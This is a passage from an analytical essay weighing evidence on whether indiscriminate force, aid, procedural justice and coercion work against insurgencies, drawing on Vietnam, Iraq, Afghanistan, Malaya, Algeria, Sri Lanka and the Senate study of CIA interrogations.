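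Hamlets on either side of a cutoff had been similar before the computer rated them. The researchers also checked a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, and found that falling below a cutoff made no difference then.

The table gives the estimated effect of an average amount of bombing over the study period, compared with none.

| Local outcome | Change in probability |
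|---|---|
| The village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | +27 percentage points |
| The Vietcong's political organization is active | +25 |
| The Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The damage also compounded, because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. A planner who trusted the scores would have seen the hamlet getting worse and thought it needed more bombing.

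These estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginal score. If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its rating. The study is therefore strong evidence against bombing on weak information, but it provides little evidence about strikes on well-identified targets.

Under American rules in Vietnam, an air strike needed the approval of a Vietnamese official, and villagers were supposed to receive a warning unless troops were fighting nearby. But some officials gave blanket approval for their whole area, and leaflets fell so often and so widely that villagers could not tell whether their village was a target. In a survey of generals who had served there, only 19 percent said that soldiers had followed the rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public. We therefore can't learn from the results in Vietnam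 what happens when an army follows strict rules.

In a second, closer comparison, Dell and Querubin looked at hamlets near the boundary between two military regions of South Vietnam. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local militias and built schools and roads. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large search-and-destroy raids. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Vietcong attacks and a smaller Vietcong presence, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The two sides had been similar before the troops arrived, but the comparison can't separate the effect of using less firepower from that of living in the villages or building schools.

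### Why the findings clash

Kocher and his colleagues suggested that their result might differ from Lyall's because they measured control and he measured attacks. A village with few attacks may be at peace, or the insurgents may control it so completely that they have nobody to attack. This is a good reason to be careful with Lyall's figures, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Dell and Querubin found that attacks rose too. The time allowed for a reaction can't explain it either, because the change Kocher's team found in Vietnam appeared within three months, about as long as Lyall watched each Chechen village.

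Their other explanation is more promising. Chechen insurgents fought in groups of 10 to 25, mostly organized village by village, and depended on their neighbours, so they had reason to listen if those neighbours demanded an end to attacks. The Vietcong belonged to a disciplined national organization with support from North Vietnam, so a village had little influence over them. The Americans used leaflets to tell villagers to make the Vietcong leave, but unarmed farmers had little power to do so.

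Lyall later studied a third war in *Bombing to Lose?*, a working paper on Afghanistan. He used records of nearly 23,000 American air strikes and low passes by aircraft that did not fire. This time he found that insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days afterward. Civilian deaths explained little of the increase, and he argued that the Taliban attacked to show they were still strong.

The Vietcong and the Taliban had sanctuary and help from abroad, while the Chechens were increasingly isolated. By 2005, perhaps 500 to 750 of more than 10,000 Chechen fighters remained. This pattern fits Kalyvas's exception for very unequal contests, though three wars are too few to confirm it. If he is right, indiscriminate force works best when a government needs it least, against opponents already close to defeat.

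### Civilian deaths and tips

According to the information model, government forces that kill civilians should receive fewer tips and face more insurgent attacks. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) tested the prediction about attacks, using the dates and locations of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks rose in an area after the American-led Coalition killed civilians there. They fell after insurgents killed civilians, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had the most support.

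In a 2010 draft of *Who Takes the Blame?*, the effect lasted less than four weeks. We would expect a short effect if information was the cause, because a witness can stop talking to soldiers the same day, while recruiting and training a new fighter usually takes longer. But existing insurgents could also take revenge quickly, so the timing alone doesn't show that information was the cause.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) uses more direct evidence, declassified records of the tips that Iraqis gave to the Coalition. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. Areas with heavy fighting might differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the paper relies on the element of luck in whether a bomb or a bullet hits a bystander. Two equally fierce firefights may kill different numbers of civilians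 because of where people happened to be standing.

The response in Afghanistan was slower. Condra, Shapiro and two colleagues found that attacks rose for between six weeks and six months after international forces killed civilians. This fits revenge or recruitment better than a brief loss of tips. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Shapiro said in Washington in 2010 that avoiding two such incidents would mean about one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks. In Helmand, the most violent province, avoiding ten would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

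These benefits are real but modest, and they don't account for any harm to soldiers from restraint. Suppose that avoiding ten incidents meant American soldiers went without air support in 50 firefights and suffered three more casualties as a result. The stricter rules would then have caused more American casualties than they prevented in those six weeks. The balance might change over a longer period, and the rules would also have saved Afghan civilians' lives.

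Civilians do not always judge the two sides equally. In 2011, Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun parts of Afghanistan. Asking directly about support for the Taliban would have been dangerous, so the interviewers asked about policies such as prison reform. They told some men, chosen at random, that the Taliban backed the policy, told others that the international forces did, and mentioned no backer to the rest. Lower support for a policy among men who were told that the international forces backed it indicated a low opinion of those forces.

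Men who reported harm by the international forces were less favourable to those forces and more favourable to the Taliban. Men who reported harm by the Taliban were no more favourable to the international forces, and only slightly less favourable to the Taliban. The researchers attributed this difference to group loyalty, arguing that people excuse harm done by their own side. However, they randomized the wording of the questions, not who was harmed. Some of the men may already have supported the Taliban, which could have exposed them to raids or affected whom they blamed.

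*Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, however, used declassified military records to show that Afghan civilians did give security forces intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians. Both findings can be true, because a farmer may dislike foreign soldiers and still tell them about a bomb that could kill his children, as the information model predicts.

An unconstrained adversary can therefore lose information through its brutality, but a defender shouldn't count on this where people regard the adversary as one of their own. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, recommended publicizing the harm that insurgents do. The Afghan survey suggests such a campaign would persuade fewer people if it came from a foreign army.

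### Services and sabotage

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter tested the other half of their model with American reconstruction spending in Iraq. One programme let military commanders pay for small local projects, such as repairing a water supply or clearing rubbish. Officers spent most in the most violent places, which at first made the money seem to increase violence. The researchers therefore compared changes in spending with changes in violence within the same district.

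They found that spending reduced violence, but the effect was clear only from 2007, when the American "surge" moved more troops into Iraqi neighbourhoods. A later study by the same three researchers and Erin Troland found that projects worked best when they cost less than $50,000, many troops were nearby and development experts advised the commanders. Commanders did not choose projects at random, so some may have spent more where they already saw conditions improving.

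In the Philippines, aid had the opposite effect. *Aid Under Fire* (Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston, 2014) studied a large programme that paid for projects chosen by villagers. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province could join, so the researchers compared places just above and just below the cutoff. Those that barely qualified suffered many more casualties than those that barely missed out. Most of the increase came from insurgent attacks while officials were still preparing the projects.

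Crost and his colleagues concluded that the insurgents attacked because they expected the aid to weaken their support. If so, the result is consistent with the idea that services win people over. The simple information model leaves out the possibility that insurgents will destroy a service or frighten away the people who provide it. Aid that is hard to sabotage should then work better. The same researchers later found that cash payments to poor Filipino families, which the government assigned to villages at random, reduced both violence and insurgent influence.

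In the largest experiment in a war zone, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov followed 500 Afghan villages, half of which had been assigned by lottery to the country's main development programme. Dell and Querubin note that the programme improved security and attitudes to the government, but only in regions that were already fairly secure. Renard Sexton similarly found that American military aid in Afghanistan reduced violence in districts that government forces controlled but increased it in contested ones.

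This evidence favours Kalyvas's view that control must come before services, because aid worked best where soldiers had already made it safe for people to accept it. A defender that relied on benefits alone because its rules kept it from protecting anyone would probably fail and might endanger the recipients.

### Fair treatment and cooperation

Some advocates of restraint make a stronger claim, that people cooperate with an authority because they consider it legitimate, even when they gain nothing from doing so. The psychologist Tom Tyler did the most to develop this claim. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports his interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them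 fairly than on whether they had won their case or escaped a fine.

Tyler called this *procedural justice*. It has four parts: officials let people give their side of the story, apply the rules neutrally, treat people with respect, and show that they mean well. In 2010, Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq applied the idea to terrorism by interviewing 300 Muslims in New York. Those who thought the police made and carried out their counterterrorism policies fairly were more willing to work with them and to report possible threats.

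Surveys like these can't show which came first. Someone who already trusts the government may be both more willing to report a threat and more likely to call a police officer fair. It is also much easier to say you would report a neighbour than to do it.

Experiments have produced weaker results. Police in Queensland, Australia, used a script based on Tyler's principles at 30 roadside breath-testing operations and followed their usual routine at another 30. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers who received the new treatment were, if anything, less satisfied.

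David Weisburd and colleagues ran a more demanding trial in three American cities, published in 2022. They randomly chose some officers for 40 hours of training in procedural justice, then assigned them to small, high-crime areas. The trained officers treated people more respectfully and made fewer arrests, and recorded crime was about 14 percent lower in their areas than in the comparison areas. But residents did not see the police as more legitimate. Greater restraint did not hamper these officers, and the lower crime apparently did not result from a change in public opinion.

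The broadest test, which Graeme Blair and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021, covered Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. In randomly chosen areas, police forces introduced community policing, such as neighbourhood meetings, regular foot patrols and ways for residents to report problems. The researchers studied 516 areas with about nine million people and surveyed more than 18,000 residents. The programmes did not increase trust in the police, lead people to give the police more information or reduce crime.

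The researchers suggested several reasons. Senior officers lost interest or moved to other posts, the police transferred officers who had got to know an area, and many stations lacked the staff or fuel to act on what residents told them. Most of these were failures to carry out the programme fully, but a defender who tried the same thing would probably face them too.

The trials mainly tested more frequent police meetings and patrols, a narrower change than obedience to rules. For the most part, the police did not accept new limits on force or new penalties for abuse, so a resident who feared a beating or a demand for a bribe had much the same reason to stay silent as before. Even a resident who trusted the officers had little reason to report a second burglary if nobody had investigated the first.

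## Historical comparison: Malaya, Algeria and Iraq

Studies of single villages can't explain why a government won or lost a whole war, so researchers also study the histories of individual campaigns. Britain in Malaya is the usual example of success, and France in Algeria is the usual example of failure. Metz recalled in *Book Review* (2022) that the US Army's staff college taught them that way when it rebuilt its counterinsurgency courses after Vietnam. The American campaign in Iraq is the best-known case of a war that seemed lost and then turned around.

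| | Malaya, 1948–60 | Algeria, 1954–62 | Iraq, 2003–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 5 million | about 10 million | about 25 million |
| Main forces against the insurgents | about 40,000 Commonwealth regulars, plus police and up to 250,000 home guards | over 400,000 French troops, plus Algerian auxiliaries | up to about 170,000 American troops, plus Iraqi forces |
| Soldiers and police killed | about 1,900 | about 25,000 | about 4,500 Americans and more than 10,000 Iraqis |
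| Other deaths | about 6,700 guerrillas and 2,500 civilians | estimates from 250,000 to 1.5 million Algerians, fighters included | more than 110,000 civilians |
| Result | The insurgents lost, and Malaya became independent under their opponents | The insurgents' army was close to defeat, but they took power at independence | Violence fell sharply in 2007, and full-scale war returned in 2014 |

### Malaya

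Malaya was a British colony that exported tin and rubber. The colonial government declared an emergency in June 1948, after communist guerrillas killed three European plantation managers. Most of the guerrillas were ethnic Chinese. They got food, money and information from poor Chinese families who had settled on the edge of the jungle, usually without title to the land.

The first response was harsh and poorly targeted. Emergency regulations let the government hold suspects without trial, deport them, and hang people for carrying weapons. Soldiers made mass arrests and burned homes. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards killed 24 unarmed villagers on a rubber estate at Batang Kali. Officials said the men had tried to escape. In 1970 several of the soldiers told a newspaper that this was untrue, but the police investigation that followed ended without charges. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court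 ruled that the government did not have to hold an inquiry.

In 1950 General Harold Briggs drew up a plan to separate the guerrillas in Malaya from their suppliers. The army moved about half a million people, a tenth of the population, into guarded "New Villages". *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (Hazelton, 2017) uses British archives to describe the operations. Soldiers arrived at dawn without warning, rounded everyone up, burned the old village and drove off or slaughtered the animals. In the new villages, guards searched residents twice a day. In some areas shops could sell rice only after cooking it, because cooked rice spoils too quickly to smuggle into the jungle. The authorities also deported 31,249 people between 1948 and 1955. As late as 1956, the director of operations credited the army's progress to "screwing down the people in the strongest and sternest manner".

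These controls hurt the guerrillas. Incidents fell from an average of 507 a month in 1951 to 89 in 1954, and guerrillas who surrendered in 1954 mentioned hunger, pressure from the army and a loss of faith in victory.

Much of the army's information came from people who did not particularly like the British. The police paid large rewards, and a guerrilla who surrendered could earn one by leading soldiers to his old camp. In March 1952, after guerrillas killed 12 people near the town of Tanjong Malim, General Gerald Templer confined the residents to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. He then gave every household a form for naming communists anonymously. The curfew was a collective punishment, but the forms reduced the danger of informing, which is a problem described in the information model.

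Templer, who ran both the government and the army from 1952 to 1954, also offered incentives. Residents of the New Villages gradually received land titles, elected councils and better services, and more Chinese residents could become citizens. From 1953 the government lifted food controls and curfews in districts that the guerrillas had left, so villagers could expect a better life if the guerrillas stayed away. Britain had also promised independence, which it granted in 1957, and this deprived the communists of their most popular cause. The last few hundred guerrillas retreated to the Thai border.

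A campaign remembered for winning hearts and minds was therefore heavily coercive, but it's hard to say how much the coercion contributed to the victory. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, called the victory "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The guerrillas were isolated and had no outside support, and the Korean War raised exports of tin and rubber just when the government needed money.

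Malaya is also an awkward model for a rule-bound defender, because the government mostly kept to the law by writing very permissive laws. Robert Thompson, a British official who served there, later argued that a government fighting insurgents may pass tough laws but must obey them itself. Obeying its own laws makes a government predictable, which helps people see how to stay safe, but the laws can still be harsh. Forced resettlement like Malaya's would be harder to justify legally today, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans governments that accept it from forcibly moving civilians in a civil war unless the civilians' safety or imperative military reasons require it.

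### Algeria

Algeria was legally part of France, and about a million European settlers dominated some nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt against French rule in November 1954. France described its response as keeping order and refused to call it a war, so it treated captured rebels as criminals rather than prisoners of war. In March 1956 the French parliament gave the government special powers to rule Algeria by decree. In January 1957 the government handed police powers in Algiers to General Jacques Massu's paratroopers.

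An FLN network had been bombing cafés and other public places in the city. Massu's men numbered the houses in Muslim districts, made residents responsible for reporting on their own buildings, and seized thousands of people for questioning. They tortured many of the detainees, often with electric shocks or water. By October 1957 they had killed or captured the network's leaders, and the bombings had largely stopped.

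French officers credited torture with much of this success. One of them, Paul Aussaresses, admitted decades later that he had tortured and killed prisoners, but still maintained that it had been necessary. The political scientist Darius Rejali argued that the army owed more to its census of the city, its informers and the FLN members who changed sides. The army used all these methods at once, and fear of torture may have persuaded some FLN members to change sides, so we can't fully separate the effects. Torture very probably produced some true names along with false ones. Nobody knows how many of the true ones the army would have found without torture, using its thousands of soldiers and its other methods.

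Paul Teitgen, a senior police official in Algiers whom the Germans had tortured during the Second World War, counted more than 3,000 people who had disappeared in custody. He protested, but he had no power over the paratroopers and resigned in 1957.

One of the French army's most damaging operations was a deception. Captain Paul-Alain Léger used former FLN members to plant evidence that the rebels' mountain units were full of French agents. The rebel commander Amirouche believed it and tortured and executed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of his own fighters. The victims had no independent court to appeal to, and each false confession under torture led to more arrests, which suggests that an adversary without rules can be easier to turn against itself.

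In the countryside, the army moved more than two million people, over a fifth of the Muslim population, into camps and guarded settlements. Conditions in many were terrible. In 1959 the French press published a report by Michel Rocard, a young official who later became prime minister, on hunger and child deaths in the camps.

The FLN also had a sanctuary and a growing army in Tunisia. In 1957 France finished the Morice Line, an electrified fence with minefields and patrols along the Tunisian border. When the rebels tried to break through in the first five months of 1958, about 2,400 of them died, compared with 279 on the French side. The barrier worked much better than attacking the sanctuary. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef and killed about 70 people. The international outcry helped bring down the government in Paris and, a few weeks later,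 return Charles de Gaulle to power.

General Maurice Challe then turned to the rebels inside Algeria. From 1959 he concentrated his best troops on one region at a time, then left small units, many of them made up of Algerians, to track the survivors. The rebels lost roughly half their fighters inside the country to his campaign. The rest split into small bands that could do little more than hide.

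France still had no political offer that could compete with independence. De Gaulle promised jobs, land and housing in 1958, but real equality would have ended the settlers' dominance and given nine million Muslims a large say in French politics. Neither the settlers nor most politicians in Paris wanted that. In December 1960 huge crowds carrying FLN flags filled the Muslim districts of Algiers, where the paratroopers had destroyed the FLN's network three years earlier. The army had stopped people from acting on their support for the FLN, but hadn't changed that support. In January 1961 about three-quarters of voters approved self-determination for Algeria, and France agreed to independence in March 1962.

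France lost Algeria for reasons besides torture. A law-abiding army would have had the same trouble finding a settlement that both settlers and Muslims could accept. De Gaulle also had other reasons to leave, including the expense of the war and France's isolation abroad. Merom and Mack disagree about how far the brutality turned the French public against the war.

The war also endangered democracy in France. In April 1961 Challe and three other generals tried to overthrow de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. Yves Godard, a colonel who had helped run the Battle of Algiers, joined the OAS, a terrorist group that fought against independence. These men felt that de Gaulle had betrayed them, so the lawless methods of 1957 were not the only cause of their revolt. But politicians had allowed the army to work outside the law against the FLN, and some of its officers then did the same against the government.

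### Iraq

After invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States faced several insurgencies at once. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the old government, fought the Americans and the new Shiite-led state, while al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed Shiite civilians to provoke a sectarian war.

The Geneva Conventions bound American troops in Iraq, but in late 2003 guards at the Abu Ghraib prison beat prisoners, humiliated them sexually and threatened them with dogs. Photographs the guards had taken became public in April 2004. Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers, none of them a senior officer.

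Military intelligence officers told the Red Cross that 70 to 90 percent of detainees in Iraq had been arrested by mistake. If that was roughly right, staying out of the insurgency gave an Iraqi man little protection from arrest. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded special operations forces in Iraq, later said that nearly every first-time jihadist his forces met claimed the Abu Ghraib scandal had moved him to act. Prisoners have reasons to tell their captors this, so it is weak evidence of how many people joined because of the scandal.

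In December 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps published Field Manual 3-24, a new guide to counterinsurgency. It told soldiers to protect civilians, restore basic services and help build a government under law, and warned that harming civilians creates support for insurgents. Its lead author, Conrad Crane, told Hazelton that the writers had found positive examples in Malaya. The popular memory of Malaya may therefore have influenced what American soldiers did in Baghdad.

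In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced a "surge" of about 30,000 extra troops under General David Petraeus, who had overseen the writing of the counterinsurgency manual. Units moved out of large bases into small neighbourhood posts, patrolled on foot and guarded Iraqi civilians directly. The campaign was also more coercive than it is reputed to be. The army put concrete walls around parts of Baghdad and held about 25,000 detainees by late 2007. American aircraft dropped roughly six times as many bombs that year as in 2006.

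Between May and December 2007, monthly deaths fell from 126 to 23 among American troops and from more than 1,700 to about 500 among Iraqi civilians. But the Anbar Awakening, a tribal revolt against al-Qaeda, had begun in autumn 2006. It spread to other regions as the Sons of Iraq, whose members the United States paid about $300 a month.

### Troops, tribes or both?

In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) tried to work out which change had cut the violence. They combined 193,264 military records of violent incidents with interviews of 70 coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts that had accounted for 90 percent of the incidents in 2006. They asked what should have happened in particular districts if each explanation were true.

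One popular explanation, that the sectarian killing slowed because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived close enough together to fight, fits poorly with where the violence happened. Much of it had been in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni. In Baghdad, Shiite militias that had driven Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods went on to attack purely Sunni ones next door. By mid-2007 they had taken perhaps half of the large Sunni area in the centre, so they still had plenty of people to attack when the killing slowed.

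If the Awakening could have succeeded without the surge, earlier revolts against al-Qaeda should have succeeded too. Biddle and his colleagues found four, and all of them failed:

| Revolt | Date | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The Albu Nimr tribe | 2004 | About a dozen American soldiers worked with the tribe, and it collapsed under al-Qaeda's counterattacks |
| The Hamza Brigade | 2005 | It asked for American help and received little, and al-Qaeda drove it out of the town of al-Qaim |
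| The Desert Protectors | Autumn 2005 | About a third of the members resigned when the Americans insisted that they serve away from home |
| The Anbar People's Council | November 2005 to January 2006 | Al-Qaeda killed 70 people at a recruitment drive and almost half of the founding elders |

By contrast, the Awakening survived the assassination of its first leader, Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, in 2007. Biddle and his colleagues thought it survived because the surge put enough troops near the tribes to protect them when al-Qaeda struck back. The tribes also made the troops more effective. According to *Giving the Surge Partial Credit for Iraq's 2007 Reduction in Violence*, the Belfer Center's summary of the study, the men who changed sides revealed who the remaining insurgents were, where they were and how they worked. Without this help, the researchers argued, the violence would have stayed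 very high until American voters lost patience. They concluded that reducing the violence required both the surge and the Awakening.

This is a careful test, but it doesn't settle the question. All the interviews were with coalition officers, who may have overrated the protection they provided. The Awakening also began months before the surge, when Sunnis had new reasons to want American help because they were losing Baghdad to the Shiite militias. The fifth revolt might therefore have done better than the first four even with fewer troops. Biddle and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no random variation in troop levels or methods to separate these effects.

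Other researchers disputed the facts. The *Critique of "Testing the Surge"* (2012), on the blog Musings on Iraq, objected that the study had misread the fighting in Baghdad as a constant battle for territory. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, examined the military's incident records and concluded that violence had generally peaked before the surge. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between areas, since Biddle and his colleagues themselves found that violence began to fall eight months earlier in Sunni areas than in mixed ones.

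If they are right, the extra troops helped most by keeping informers and defectors alive. A defender can do this lawfully, though in Iraq it also had to tolerate some injustice. Many of the Sons of Iraq had fought the Americans, and a government that insisted on prosecuting them all would have had few allies in Anbar.

The Iraqi government gradually took over responsibility for the Sons of Iraq from late 2008. It promised to hire about 20,000 of their roughly 100,000 members into the security forces and to find civilian work for others, but it was slow to do so and arrested some of their leaders. American troops left at the end of 2011. In April 2013 Iraqi forces killed dozens of people at a Sunni protest camp in Hawija. Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, seized Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul that June, when a much larger government force fled. The broken promises probably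 made Sunnis less willing to resist Islamic State, but the group had also gained weapons, recruits and a refuge in Syria's civil war.

### Hazelton's argument for coercion

Hazelton thinks that admirers of these campaigns have misunderstood why governments win. In her "coercion theory", a government gains the cooperation of rival elites, such as warlords, traditional rulers and defecting rebels, by offering them money, official posts or immunity from prosecution. It also controls civilians by force, so that they can't supply the insurgents, and attacks the insurgents until they lose the ability and the will to fight. Popular support matters little in this theory, whereas in the view she criticizes, a government defeats insurgents by making reforms that benefit everyone and by sparing civilians, which wins it popular support and information.

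Elites are worth buying because they know more than ordinary civilians. A farmer may have seen where some rebels slept last night, but he probably doesn't know which of their commanders are quarrelling. Elites may also bring their own fighters.

Hazelton tested the theory on wars that supporters of reform cite as models. In Malaya, the elite bargain was partly a retreat from reform. Britain had planned in 1946 to give all residents equal rights, but Malay leaders objected, and in 1948 Britain replaced the plan with a federation that protected Malay privileges. In Dhofar, a region of Oman that rebelled between 1965 and 1975, British-led forces surrounded the main town with barbed wire, restricted food and burned crops. An amnesty brought former rebels into militias whose members knew the language and the people. Hazelton found no systematic reforms there during the war.

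Hazelton (2021), in *Bullets Not Ballots*, extended the argument to other campaigns, including those in Greece and the Philippines.

Her date for Britain's success in Malaya is too early. She wrote that Britain had ended the serious threat by 1949, before it gave civilians any benefits. But by her own figures the guerrillas were still causing about 500 incidents a month in 1951, and that October they killed the British high commissioner, Henry Gurney. Most of the resettlement also took place after 1950, so it can't have caused a victory in 1949. If resettlement broke the insurgency between 1951 and 1954, much of her argument still holds. But the government was also extending citizenship and improving the New Villages in those years, so the timing no longer rules out reform as a cause.

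Fitzsimmons said that her claims about 1949 and the absence of reform were inaccurate. He agreed with two earlier reviewers, David Ucko and Jason Fritz, that she had drawn too sharp a contrast between governance and coercion, since traditional writers on counterinsurgency had never recommended relying only on reforms for everyone. He also cited South Vietnam as a counterexample, because in 1970 it gave land to its tenant farmers, including those who had sympathized with the Vietcong. A former Communist Party member told a researcher that the reform was one reason it had become harder to gather food, intelligence and recruits.

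Hazelton looked only at wars in which the government survived, so it is hard to tell whether coercion causes victory. Most losing governments may also control civilians by force. France lost Algeria despite using such force on a far larger scale than Britain did in Malaya. Hazelton could reply that Algeria lies outside her theory, which covers governments with a Western patron. She could also reply that France never struck a bargain with the FLN's leaders or other rivals who mattered, but that would make the bargain at least as important as the force.

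Her account of El Salvador supports the same conclusion. The government there bombed, tortured and displaced civilians, but it neither won over rival elites nor cut the rebels off from their supporters, and it had to settle with the rebels. So by Hazelton's own account, killing civilians is not enough. Success seems to depend on whether the army controls the flow of food, money and people. She counts rationing, resettlement and shelling together as force against civilians, although the difference between them is crucial for a rule-bound defender, which may be able to ration food lawfully but can't shell a village to frighten its residents.

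As Metz pointed out, she also measures success narrowly, by military victory rather than by a better peace or lasting political stability. She concludes that outside powers should consider the human and moral harm involved in winning before they decide to intervene, and she does not recommend brutality.

### Sri Lanka: a brutal victory

Sri Lanka better supports the view that brutality wins. The Tamil Tigers had fought since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east of the island. They ran their own courts, navy and small air force, recruited children, and carried out hundreds of suicide attacks. After a ceasefire broke down in 2006, President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government decided to destroy them.

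The government prepared well, expanding the army to about 200,000 soldiers and using the navy to sink the ships that carried the Tigers' weapons. One of the Tigers' main commanders, known as Karuna, had broken away in 2004 with thousands of fighters, and his men helped the government take the east. The army captured the Tigers' administrative capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009.

In the months that followed, the army trapped the Tigers and some 300,000 civilians in a shrinking strip of coast. It shelled areas where it had told civilians to shelter, and hit hospitals. The Tigers used the civilians as cover and shot people who tried to leave. The government kept out most journalists and aid workers, so few outsiders saw what was happening. A UN panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died, a figure the government rejected. The army killed the Tigers' leader, Velupillai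 Prabhakaran, in May 2009 and then held most of the survivors in closed camps for months. The government made no serious political offer to the Tamils, yet no comparable insurgency has emerged since.

The victory shows that brutality does not always fail. It fits Kalyvas's exception for very unequal contests, because by 2009 the Tigers could no longer protect anyone. They had also chosen to hold a front line like a regular army, so government soldiers had less need of informers to find them.

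But most of the estimated civilian deaths came after the fall of Kilinochchi, when the Tigers had already lost nearly all their territory. The army's growth, Karuna's defection and the sinking of the supply ships had done much to decide the war by then, and none of them required shelling hospitals. A defender of the government's methods could argue that a slower siege would have given foreign states time to impose a ceasefire, as India had effectively done in 1987. Speed may therefore have mattered, but this argument applies only to the last few months, when the government was already winning.

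### What three chosen cases cannot establish

Malaya, Algeria and Iraq are famous cases that people usually choose to illustrate a lesson. They aren't a random sample of the wars in which governments tried a particular method, so we can't use them to estimate how often that method works.

The wars in Malaya and Algeria differed in too many ways to show why Britain succeeded and France failed. Compared with the insurgents in Malaya, the FLN in Algeria had a sanctuary, foreign support and a much larger share of the population behind it. It also fought a government that had a million settlers to satisfy and refused independence until late in the war. Any one of these five differences could explain the outcomes, and two wars aren't enough to choose between them. Adding Iraq doesn't help much, since it differed from both in other ways, such as the sectarian war between the insurgents and a third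 side.

Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 1960 a French officer could have described Algeria as a military success, and in 2011 an American officer could have said the same of Iraq.

Hand-picked cases can still refute a sweeping claim. In Malaya, the government coerced civilians severely and won, which contradicts the belief that only gentle campaigns succeed. France nearly destroyed the insurgent army in Algeria but still lost the country. Neither case can show that the coercion was necessary, because no one knows how the Malayan campaign would have ended with fewer deportations, or whether Algiers would have stayed quiet if Massu's men had carried out their census without torture.

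## Inquiries and experiments on torture, internment and mass surveillance

Officials who torture prisoners, lock up suspects without trial or collect everyone's phone records usually argue that lawful methods would have failed or taken too long. As with the torture in Algiers, testing that argument requires comparing what these methods produced with what lawful methods produced or could have produced, because results alone don't show that they were necessary.

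### The CIA's prisoners

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on some of them. Interrogators waterboarded prisoners, slammed them against walls and kept them awake for up to 180 hours. The CIA's *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014) dates the last use of the techniques to December 2007. President Barack Obama banned them in January 2009.

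The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and identified 119 prisoners. The CIA had used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Seven of the 39 gave no intelligence, and several others invented information, some of it about the threats that worried the CIA most. The committee found that the CIA had wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119 (The Irish Times, *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*).

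The other 32 prisoners gave some intelligence, but that doesn't show that the techniques worked. Interrogators usually began using them as soon as a prisoner arrived, so nobody learned what he would have said otherwise. Some prisoners gave important and accurate information before interrogators used the techniques on them, or without ever being subjected to them.

The staff also checked 20 successes that the CIA often credited to the techniques, and rejected the claim in every case. Some had nothing to do with what prisoners said. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began. These were the agency's favourite examples, so their failure is stronger evidence against the techniques than the failure of 20 random cases would be.

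It can be hard to tell whether the CIA's interrogation techniques produced a piece of intelligence. In April 2002 Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first prisoner, told FBI agents about a man who wanted to build a radioactive bomb, which helped them identify an American named José Padilla. The CIA did not start its full programme of techniques on Abu Zubaydah until August, but it said interrogators had already been depriving him of sleep in April, and sleep deprivation later became one of the techniques.

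The second case is the search for Osama bin Laden's courier. The committee found that Hassan Ghul gave the best information of any prisoner, and that he gave it before the CIA treated him harshly. The CIA answered that another prisoner had already identified the man as a courier after harsh treatment, and that Ghul became more definite after he was treated harshly himself. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom the CIA had waterboarded 183 times, said that the courier had retired. CIA analysts later took this lie as a sign that the courier mattered, but it is hard to count it as a success for the interrogators, since he had managed to withhold the truth from them.

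In its response to a draft of the study, the CIA (2014) insisted that the programme had produced unique intelligence that helped stop plots, capture terrorists and save lives. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence, which it called "unknowable". Both claims can be true, because a tortured prisoner can be the first person to reveal a fact that investigators would have found anyway. But by making the second claim, the CIA gave up the argument that torture was necessary. It also admitted that it had never thoroughly and independently analysed whether the techniques worked, and that it had let the contractors who helped design them take part in judging their effectiveness.

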